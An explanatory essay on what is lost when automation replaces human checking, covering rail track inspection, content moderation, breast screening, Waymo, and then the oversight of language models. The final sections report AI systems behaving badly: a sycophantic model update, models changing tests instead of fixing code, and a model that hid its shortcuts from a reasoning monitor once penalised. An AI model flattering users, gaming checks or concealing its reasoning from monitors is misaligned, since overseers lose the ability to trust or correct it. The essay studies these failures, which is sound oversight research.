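The waiver specifies when the second weekly inspection must resume. The regulator sorts track into classes by permitted speed, and faster classes have stricter geometry limits. The waiver counts a defect wherever trains would have to slow by at least one class for the track to comply, and a severe defect wherever they would have to slow by two or more. If the equipment finds more than 2.0 defects or 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles tested, the railroad must return to the normal inspection schedule the following week and stay on it until neither rate exceeds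 its limit.

These limits are stricter than the industry wanted. It had proposed limits of 4 defects and 0.2 severe defects per 100 miles, and would have let a railroad keep the relief until it exceeded a limit two months in a row. But the Federal Railroad Administration counts only gauge, profile, alignment, crosslevel, warp and the speed limit in curves, all of which the equipment measures. A cracked rail or a rotten tie affects the count only if it has already changed the track's shape.

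The trigger is therefore good at catching neglected track geometry but poor at catching harm from the missing inspections. If inspectors who come half as often began to overlook loose fasteners, the geometry figures could stay well within the limits, and the second inspection would not return.

Averaging can also hide a bad route. Railroads choose how to group their routes, and the limits apply to each group's average. If a group has 20 routes of 100 miles, one with 15 defects and the others with one each, the average is 1.7 defects per 100 miles, which is within the limit. The agency tells railroads to consider similarities in traffic and tonnage when they form groups. It also forbids them to lower the speed limit just before a measuring run and raise it again afterwards without repairs, because that would reduce the defect count without changing the track.

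Several other conditions provide information that the trigger does not use.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly visual inspection | Any defect a person can notice | Half as many visits as before |
| Monthly reports that separate visual from automated finds | Changes in what inspectors find, by type of defect | No record of defects that both missed |
| Measuring runs by the government's own vehicles | Errors in the railroad's geometry data | Optional |
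| Notice of every derailment within 24 hours | Failures that no inspection prevented | Arrives after the accident |

The weekly inspection is by far the most valuable of these, because it produces labels for track that the equipment passed. The agency may also send its own inspectors and can pause the waiver if their reports differ significantly from the railroad's. These visits could work like random audits, but the letter sets no minimum number.

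### The industry's tests

According to BNSF figures in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles over two years of tests, while automated measurement with reduced inspections found 4.54. A trade group quoted in Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* claims that automated inspection has in some cases reduced geometry defects by 90 percent.

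BNSF's argument was about geometry defects, which are a small part of what inspectors report. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, analysed the records that BNSF submitted before it began using the waiver and counted 7,142 defects found by people. Of these, 156, or about 2 percent, concerned geometry. BNSF's ratio of 454 to one is good evidence that people miss many geometry defects, but it is not evidence about the other 98 percent of the defects they reported.

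Norfolk Southern ran a more useful test, because it cut visual inspections substantially and recorded other kinds of defect. In comments supporting the waiver, Norfolk Southern (2025) describes the 18-month test on about 1,042 miles of track between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio. Equipment measured the track at least three times a month throughout.

| Phase | Length | Required visual inspections | Geometry defects per 100 miles | Share of defects found in switches and crossings |
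|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 months | Twice a week | 0.11 | 75% |
| II | 3 months | Once a week | 0.04 | 81% |
| III | 12 months | Twice a month | 0.02 | 89% |

The fall in geometry defects is encouraging, but reducing inspections did not cause it. Frequent measurement let the railroad find and repair bad places, which would have reduced the rate whatever the inspectors did. The numbers are also small, roughly 10, 4 and 8 defects in the three phases if the rates refer to miles tested. No comparable stretch of track kept the old schedule, so nobody can separate the effect of the measuring runs from that of the weather or ordinary maintenance.

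The last column is the basis for the railroad's claim that inspectors who spent less time on geometry found more defects elsewhere. But a share can rise without anyone finding more. If inspectors found 75 defects in switches and crossings and 25 in ordinary track during one period, then 75 and 9 in the next, the share in switches and crossings would rise from 75 to 89 percent even though inspectors found no more defects there. The railroad may be right, but to show it, it would need to publish counts, preferably with the hours inspectors spent in each place.

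The Federal Railroad Administration's own inspections provide better evidence. Its inspectors found fewer visual defects on the test track as the test went on, and their findings did not depend on the railroad's schedule or equipment. If the railroad's inspectors had been missing many more defects than before, the government's inspectors should have found more, unless the track was improving for other reasons. Norfolk Southern calls this evidence clear. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded only that the test programmes as a whole had demonstrated "potential safety benefits" and that a fuller assessment needed more data.

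Norfolk Southern also reports that its required visual inspections found no broken rails in the 18 months. The signal system detected most of the few that occurred, and a vibration monitor, a maintenance gang, a welder and a supervisor on a special inspection found the rest. This is a fair argument that a second weekly visit adds little protection against broken rails where there are signals. However, inspectors made only two required visits a month for most of the test, so they had fewer chances to find a broken rail.

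### What the equipment does not measure

Track workers say the equipment cannot detect many defects, including shifting rock under the track, cracks in the rail, rotting ties and vegetation growing towards the trains. *Secure Tracks Act*, Baldwin and Hawley's summary of a Senate bill, adds rail wear, gaps at joints, switch components and vandalism. Inspectors may also recognise when several small faults, each harmless alone, are dangerous together.

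The industry replies that these faults show up in the geometry, because the rails move if the ties and rock fail to hold them in place. This is convincing for gradual decay, but less so for a crack, since a cracked rail can keep its shape until it breaks. Norfolk Southern asserts that its equipment picks up signs of broken rails, but its list of what found the broken rails in its own test does not include the geometry equipment. For several of the faults, the company relies on other protection, including X-ray equipment that examines the ties and the special inspections that railroads must still make after floods and severe storms.

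Inspectors also report anomalies. Roy Morrison, the union's safety director, told the Associated Press that someone who covers the same track twice a week will often sense that something is wrong before knowing what it is, then get out and measure. The federation of transport unions argues that inspectors identify problems before they become defects. Neither gives a count of such cases, and inspectors may become less skilled at noticing problems if they visit the track less often.

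BMWED states that automated inspection can detect only 26 percent of track defects and that only a human can detect the other 74 percent. Elsewhere on the same page, the 74 percent refers to defects that human inspectors identified, which excludes any they missed. The figure also fits poorly with the 2 percent of BNSF's human-found defects that concerned geometry. It is best treated as a campaign claim, though it is undisputed that the equipment measures little besides geometry.

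### The first reports from 2026

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, on about 2,200 miles of track. BNSF followed in its southern territory on 5 April and was due to add the north in July, for a total of about 23,900 miles. CSX planned to start on 1 July with more than 4,500 miles, and Norfolk Southern began in August.

The table gives the union's counts from the railroads' filings. The records submitted in advance cover a time when inspectors still had to look at the track twice a week.

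| Filing | Defects found by people | Defects found by equipment |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before the waiver | 7,142 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645 | 35 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | 90 |

A letter to Congress from the union BMWED, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), gives first-month totals of about 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found by equipment. The last two rows of the table add up to 3,170 and 247, and the union does not explain the difference. People found about 8 to 13 times as many defects as the equipment, depending on which figures are right.

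This mostly confirms that people look for more kinds of defect. It cannot show whether weekly inspections miss anything, because a defect that nobody found is in neither column (the problem of selective labels). The change over time is more informative. On Union Pacific's track, people found about 5 percent fewer defects in the first month of the waiver than in the earlier records, a difference small enough to be chance. We would expect such a small change if most defects are still there at the next inspection. But this is only one month of data, and the two filings may not cover exactly the same track and number of days.

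In BNSF's earlier records, people found at least 42 severe geometry defects and the equipment found 10, although the equipment exists to measure this kind of defect. Inspectors visited more often and covered crossovers, which the monthly runs may leave out, so the comparison does not prove that the equipment missed any defect it passed over. The union also reports many defects that inspectors found after the equipment had been over the same track. Some of these were probably of kinds the equipment cannot measure, and others may have developed in between. Outsiders could determine whether the equipment missed geometry defects by checking the raw measurements, but BMWED says that both railroads submitted summaries instead.

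The first reports also showed that automated runs left more than 1,000 miles of BNSF track and more than 100 miles of Union Pacific track untested. Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for severe defects, which should have restored their second weekly inspection, as the trigger was designed to do.

Union Pacific reported three derailments on waiver track in a little over a month, and BNSF's first report had no derailment data. Three derailments are too few to judge without knowing their causes and how many happened on the same track in earlier years.

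The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) describes four derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect on that track on 2 August. But Norfolk Southern told the newspaper that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so neither those two derailments nor a year without any there would be evidence about the safety of weekly inspections. In its letter, the regulator explicitly rules out using data from railroads that keep the old inspection frequency to show that a lower one is safe.

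The union wants Congress to restore the old schedule. In March 2026, Representative Dina Titus introduced a bill to do this (*Secure Tracks Act*, Titus 2026). In May, a House committee voted 35 to 31 to add it to a large transport bill (*Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*, Roll Call 2026). The full House had not voted on that bill by early November, and Davis (2026) thought it was unlikely to do so before the new Congress (*Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*).

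The version the committee adopted, *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026), would require two visual inspections a week on main track at moderate or higher speeds. It would also forbid any waiver whose alternative method fails to detect every condition that the regulations recognise as unsafe. That would cover the conditions the trigger misses, but no single method, including human inspection, could meet the standard. On most ordinary freight track, the bill would require one to four geometry runs a year, compared with twelve under the waiver. A rule that combined the waiver's monthly runs with two visual inspections a week would find more defects than either, but it would cost more.

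### Content moderation in 2020

Railroads have reduced human inspection gradually and with notice, but Facebook and YouTube cut back human review within days in March 2020, when the pandemic forced them to send most of their reviewers home. Both companies already used software to find posts and videos that broke their rules, and they came to rely on it more.

Facebook's enforcement report for the second quarter of 2020 shows large falls in the removal of some of the most harmful material, measured by the number of posts, photos and other items on which the company took action.

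| Type of content | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 |

The company explained that it relies heavily on human reviewers in these categories. Their decisions on individual posts also help the software find identical and nearly identical copies, so losing the reviewers reduced what the software could find as well. Over the same period, removals of hate speech on Facebook rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, so a single total for all types of content would have hidden the fall in these categories.

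When some reviewers returned in the third quarter, removals of suicide and self-injury content on Instagram went back up to about 1.3 million. This suggests that much of this material had still been there while removals were down, and that the drop wasn't simply due to people posting less of it.

Facebook normally runs an independent check, a random audit of what users view, to estimate how often they see banned material. The audit needs the same scarce reviewers as content removal. In the second quarter the company prioritized removal and could not calculate the figures for violent content or adult nudity. The audit stopped when the software's performance was unusually uncertain.

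YouTube's software could not replace reviewers' judgement either, and the company chose to remove too much rather than too little. It took down 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, nearly twice as many as in the first. Removals for child safety and violent extremism more than tripled, whereas child-safety removals on Instagram fell. The effect of sending reviewers home therefore depended on where each company set its threshold.

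When YouTube relied less on human review, users appealed about 325,000 removals, up from 166,000 in the previous quarter, and YouTube restored about 160,000 videos, up from 41,000. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25 percent to 49 percent. In September the company said it was bringing back more human review.

Appeals worked because people whose videos are removed have a reason to complain. They provide labels for false rejects, but they covered only about 3 percent of the removals in that quarter, and the people who appeal are not a random sample. Appeals don't help detect escapes, because nobody appeals against a harmful video that stays up. Viewers can report such a video, but few may do so if its audience likes it.

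In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, limited automatic detection to illegal and severe violations and began waiting for someone to report less serious ones. For the first quarter, Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying, harassment and violent content on Facebook had become slightly more common. It could report both effects because this time it had continued random sampling.

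TikTok announced cuts to its British moderation staff in August 2025 and stressed that automation already accounted for more than 85 percent of the content it removed for breaking its rules. That figure covers only removed content, so it would rise if the software found fewer violations and people found far fewer.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the best evidence that people can safely do less checking. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the places the AI had marked.

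Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group (61,248 versus 109,692). They found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with similar false alarm rates of 1.5 and 1.4 percent. Finding more cancers is promising, but it does not show how many the radiologists missed in each group.

The trial measured that with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next scheduled one, often because the woman has noticed a lump. These diagnoses do not depend on the AI or the radiologists who read the screening images. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the comparison in *The Lancet* in early 2026.

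| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20 percent, and the upper end of the interval is just below that. The result supports the claim that the reduced reading was not much worse than the standard reading, but does not establish that it was better.

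Counting interval cancers is an imperfect way to measure escapes. Some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening, and some slow-growing cancers that the readers missed will not appear until the next round or later. Both problems should affect the two groups about equally, because the women were assigned at random. A factory that compares returns before and after changing its inspection system does not have this protection.

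The recall figures need more caution. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done harm, and counting those as successes raises recall.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, so its results do not justify letting the software pass low-risk images unread. The results also cannot show whether radiologists who work this way for ten years will still read as well. A programme that keeps recording interval cancers might detect a decline.

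### Waymo and stopped school buses

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to notice or report a mistake. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation the following month.

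The fuller record came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally. In a letter of 20 November, the district listed 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five took place in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while buses were loading and unloading, and Waymo declined.

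In December Waymo issued a software recall for 3,067 vehicles over the fault. But the bus cameras recorded more violations, and the count had passed 20 when the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo reported no injuries.

The cars could detect a large yellow bus with flashing lights, so this was probably a failure of the software's judgement more than of the sensors. Waymo also had plenty of data, since its cars record their surroundings as they drive, but at least at first the recordings had no reliable label marking the car's behaviour as wrong. The school district supplied that label, and its cameras also showed that the first fix had not worked. If Waymo had tested the fix only on situations that its own software recognised as violations, it might have concluded that the problem was solved.

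The number of violations is not enough to compare Waymo with human drivers, who also pass stopped buses. A comparison would also require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. The district's bus cameras also record only one kind of mistake. They would not have recorded a similar fault in how the cars respond to a crossing guard or a funeral procession.

### Comparing the cases

The four cases differ too much to average their results. Only MASAI randomly assigned who got fewer human checks, so only it can isolate the effect of the change. Facebook and YouTube lost reviewers during a pandemic that also altered what people posted. Railroads choose which track to include in the waiver, and Waymo's cars have no matched group of human drivers.

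| Case | Human checking that remained | Source of evidence about failures | What that source could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway track | Weekly inspection of all track | Inspectors, signal systems, derailments | Faults that inspectors overlook and that cause no accident |
| Moderation in 2020 | A reduced staff | Appeals, and random samples where they continued | Harmful posts that stayed up, where sampling stopped |
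| Breast screening | At least one reader for every image | Diagnoses between screenings | Cancers that grow slowly |
| Waymo | No driver in the car | Cameras on school buses, bystanders | Mistakes away from a bus |

The evidence also arrives at different speeds. A bus camera can document a violation the same day, appeals reach a platform within days or weeks, and interval cancers take about two years to accumulate. The regulator plans to consider further cuts in inspection after only one year of the waiver. A year should be long enough to see whether track geometry improves, but it may be too short to detect rot in ties, which can take several years.

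## Ground truth in the oversight of AI models

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a problem like the factory's. An LLM can produce a wrong or harmful answer that no automated check flags. People have made many of the judgements that reveal such answers, but developers now get a growing share of those judgements from other LLMs.

### Who judges the answers

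Developers first train an LLM to predict text, then train it further to give useful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some rewards come from preference labels, which record a person's judgement of which of two answers is better. These labels correspond to the ones factories use for retraining, and inspectors' other feedback also has rough counterparts.

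| In a factory | In AI development | Automated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for retraining | Preference labels | AI feedback, which is another model's preferences or scores |
| Decisions on flagged items | People reading transcripts of a model's work | LLM judges, which are models that grade or monitor another model's output |
| Anomaly reports | Expert testers' impressions of a new model | Fixed sets of test questions, for problems somebody has named |
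| Defects discovered later | Users' reports | Simulated users, in tests before release |

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI feedback is appealing because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) describes LLMs that also review plans, drafts and other intermediate text that no person reads. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta for evaluating chatbots that answer merchants' customers. Separate LLM judges look for invented facts, skipped procedures and other faults. Another LLM plays the customer in tests, because human role-play is slow and inconsistent.

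People still do some of this work. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among the training data for that 2025 model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. Neither document gives the share of judgements that people still make, so the extent of replacement is as uncertain here as in factories.

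### An update that some testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before release. Fixed test sets measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experts also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

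The model generally did well on the test sets, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers, and it chose to launch.

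The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear from early use and user feedback. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

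This also helps explain why the A/B test looked good. The test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well. The ratings came from real people, but they were not independent enough of the training to serve as ground truth for this problem. The expert testers instead used OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy, as their standard.

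The testers' impressions were a good example of an anomaly report. They were right this time, but that doesn't show how much weight such reports deserve, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If this happened often, blocking every update they disliked would delay many good ones. Investigating would have been less disruptive. For example, OpenAI could have given the old and new models 200 messages in which a user defends a bad decision, then compared how often each model agreed.

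OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block releases based on qualitative evidence even when its measurements look good. The new tests should catch a repeat of this problem, just as a drug manufacturer can add a defect to its test kit once somebody has identified it. Somebody will again have to notice the next unfamiliar problem before a test can cover it.

### Faults that users reported first

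Models can also get worse after release without any further training. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of poor or inconsistent answers. The complaints initially looked like normal variation, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the models. At the worst point, one fault affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

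Willison's blog post about the incident, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation". Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the causes by 12 September and closed the incident five days later.

A fault in up to 16 percent of requests is thousands of times as common as the new defect on the hypothetical line, which affects one part in 20,000. The evaluations are therefore unlikely to have missed the fault mainly because they had too few test questions. They probably did not measure what had gone wrong, or did not reproduce the conditions in which it happened.

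Privacy controls, which limit engineers' access to users' conversations, also slowed the investigation. Factories avoid this problem because they own the parts they inspect. A random audit of a chatbot's answers requires either reading private conversations without permission or auditing only users who agree, and those users may not be typical.

Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default, to make it faster. On 26 March it introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, making it forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to be brief, which made the model worse at coding.

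Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems at first. The 26 March fault had also passed several human and automated reviews. Employees overlooked it partly because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of their sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get.

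The instruction to be brief had passed weeks of Anthropic's internal testing. When the company later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic could have detected this fault without users, but it ran the broader tests only after users complained.

User reports have serious gaps as well. Luo and Gao cite evidence that explicit feedback is sparse and comes disproportionately from a small group of users. People are also more likely to report a model that forgets their instructions than one that gives a plausible wrong answer, because they may never learn that the answer was wrong.

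### When two models make the same mistake

Developers can run an LLM judge on far more answers than people could read. How much this helps depends on how many errors the judge catches from the model that wrote the answers. If both models make the same mistakes, the judge approves them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The second set of results below includes questions with up to ten options, so the agreement expected by chance is lower.

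| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even after accounting for company and design.

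Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance without having learned the error from the same source, because some questions have one tempting wrong option that would mislead people too. Random choice is therefore a low standard for comparison. For a developer who relies on a judge, the cause of these shared errors matters less than the fact that they occur.

Goel and colleagues start from an existing measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is

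c_expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and the measure of similarity is

k = (c_observed − c_expected) ÷ (1 − c_expected)

Two models that are each 90 percent accurate would agree in this sense on 82 percent of questions even if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 94 percent, k is 12 ÷ 18, or about 0.67. A k of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a k of 1 means complete agreement.

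This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, but the researchers' own version, CAPA, does not. CAPA also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so two models almost evenly split between the same two answers count as similar even if their first choices differ.

They then had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, including models from other companies. The correlations between similarity and marks were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model scored 51 percent.

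A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A judge that is also 90 percent accurate answers the same questions and approves each of the model's answers that matches its own.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong answers the judge approves | About 3 | 30 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 90 | 50 |
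| All mistaken verdicts | About 93 | 80 |

The judge with shared errors makes fewer mistakes overall, so a developer comparing the two judges by accuracy would choose it. But it approves about ten times as many wrong answers as the other judge. The developer could detect this difference only with correct labels for answers the judge approved.

Adding more judges may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark published in October 2026, found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On this benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the majority vote could not be used to identify which one.

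Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, judges will become less independent while people find it harder to spot models' errors. The evidence is limited to multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old. The study also shows that similarity and high marks are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Kim and colleagues recommend using ground truth to measure each judge's errors on each model, because a judge that works well on one model may be too lenient with another.

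### Evidence the judge does not receive

A judge can also miss an error because it lacks the information needed to detect it. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, someone asked what it usually costs to add a storey to a house. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they were not enough to work out a figure. A judge that saw only this answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When the researchers also supplied the passages, the judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

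Because the answer was cautious and well written, the judge could not detect the error from the text alone.

The researchers tested three judges with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50 percent. The judges scored between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the source and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source.

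This result is encouraging for developers because supplying the right document is usually easier than building a better judge. Giving the judge only the most relevant 11 percent of the source preserved 98 percent of the recall. But when judges of news summaries received a correct reference summary as well as the original article, they lost most of the precision they had gained from the article.

Feedback from a poorly informed judge can make a model's answers worse. In one test, a model's first answers satisfied 84 percent of the user's requirements, but this fell to 70 percent after the model revised them using feedback from a judge that could not see the task. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the figure to 87 percent, and giving it an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90 percent. Hiding the whole task is extreme, but feedback from a judge that saw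 the request without the detailed requirements lowered the figure nearly as much.

These measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they could test met the stated standard.

An automated check can reach the wrong conclusion even from a complete record. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks in steps using tools) arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong numbers. If the calculator returned 29 instead of 30, an agent might continue with 30 without mentioning the error and reach the right answer.

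If an agent corrected an error caused by a faulty calculator, a check of the final answer would record a success and give no sign of the fault. Another detector, which treated repeated calculations as evidence that the agent had verified a result, would record no verification. When people reviewed the records, their agreement with the verification labels was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading some transcripts in full is therefore useful even when software has already labelled all of them.

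### Separate labels from people and judges

In Luo and Gao's design for checking automated judges, human reviewers label conversations independently of the judges. Where the labels differ, a further review determines whether to correct the human label, clarify the written guidelines or improve the judge. The team had to revise its own human reference labels.

They measure a judge by its net detection rate, the share of real failures it flags minus the share of good conversations it flags by mistake. The failure rate that the judge reports is then, on average,

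reported rate = false alarm rate + net detection rate × true failure rate

Suppose a judge flags 80 percent of failures and 5 percent of good conversations, for a net detection rate of 75 percent. If 2 percent of conversations fail, the judge flags 6.5 percent of all conversations. If the true failure rate doubles to 4 percent, it flags 8 percent, so the flagged share rises by only 1.5 points when the true rate rises by 2. If a failure occurs in only one in 20,000 conversations, nearly all the flags are false alarms, and the total is useless for detecting the failure.

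The equation works for comparing two periods only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Luo and Gao recommend measuring these rates again whenever the product, the users' requests, the guidelines or the judge changes. Each new measurement requires new human labels.

Agreement alone is not enough to show that labels are right. If two reviewers mark every conversation as free of defects, they agree perfectly but miss any defects there are. Luo and Gao note that agreement can fall while the labels improve, as reviewers begin to notice more problems. Reviewing only the conversations on which the person and the judge disagree would also miss the errors they share, as in the compressor test, so some conversations on which they agree need a second review.

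In Meta's tests, people and judges both improved over repeated audits, and combining them worked best in both settings where the researchers measured task completion. These were observational studies of a working system, so they don't establish that the design caused the improvement.

### Forecasting rare answers

An LLM may answer billions of requests a day, while a safety test typically has hundreds or thousands, so a harmful answer that never appears in testing can still appear often in use. If a test of 1,000 randomly sampled requests finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3 million failures in a billion requests.

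LLMs are easier to test than factory parts in one respect, because engineers can give a model the same request repeatedly and can often calculate the probability of a particular answer without waiting for the model to produce it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to learn more from a small sample. For each request, they measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows a specified harmful behaviour. A request with a p of one in a million can look safe in an ordinary test.

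They then look at the riskiest requests in the sample and extrapolate. The method converts each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest requests, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies −ln p by about the same factor, which is 0.7 in the invented example below.

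| Riskiest request in | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 14 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9.8 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.86 | 1 in 950 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would probably see no harmful answers, but could forecast that 100,000 requests would include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 950 attempts.

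The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that accurate, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. Their forecasts of how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions had fairly small errors.

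A factor of ten is a wide margin, but accepting it is much better than treating a test with no failures as proof of safety. The largest experiments covered up to 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, so forecasts for billions of requests would depend on the linear trend continuing far beyond that range.

The method cannot forecast a kind of failure that nobody has named, because somebody must specify the behaviour in advance for software to decide whether each answer shows it. It could have helped OpenAI estimate how often an updated model would praise a dangerous decision, if the company had thought to measure that. Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests will differ from the sample only in number. A new use of the model could break this assumption.

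### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another LLM can monitor this text for signs of cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write that it will change the tests instead. This monitoring can reveal shortcuts that are hard to spot in the finished work.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run that made a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

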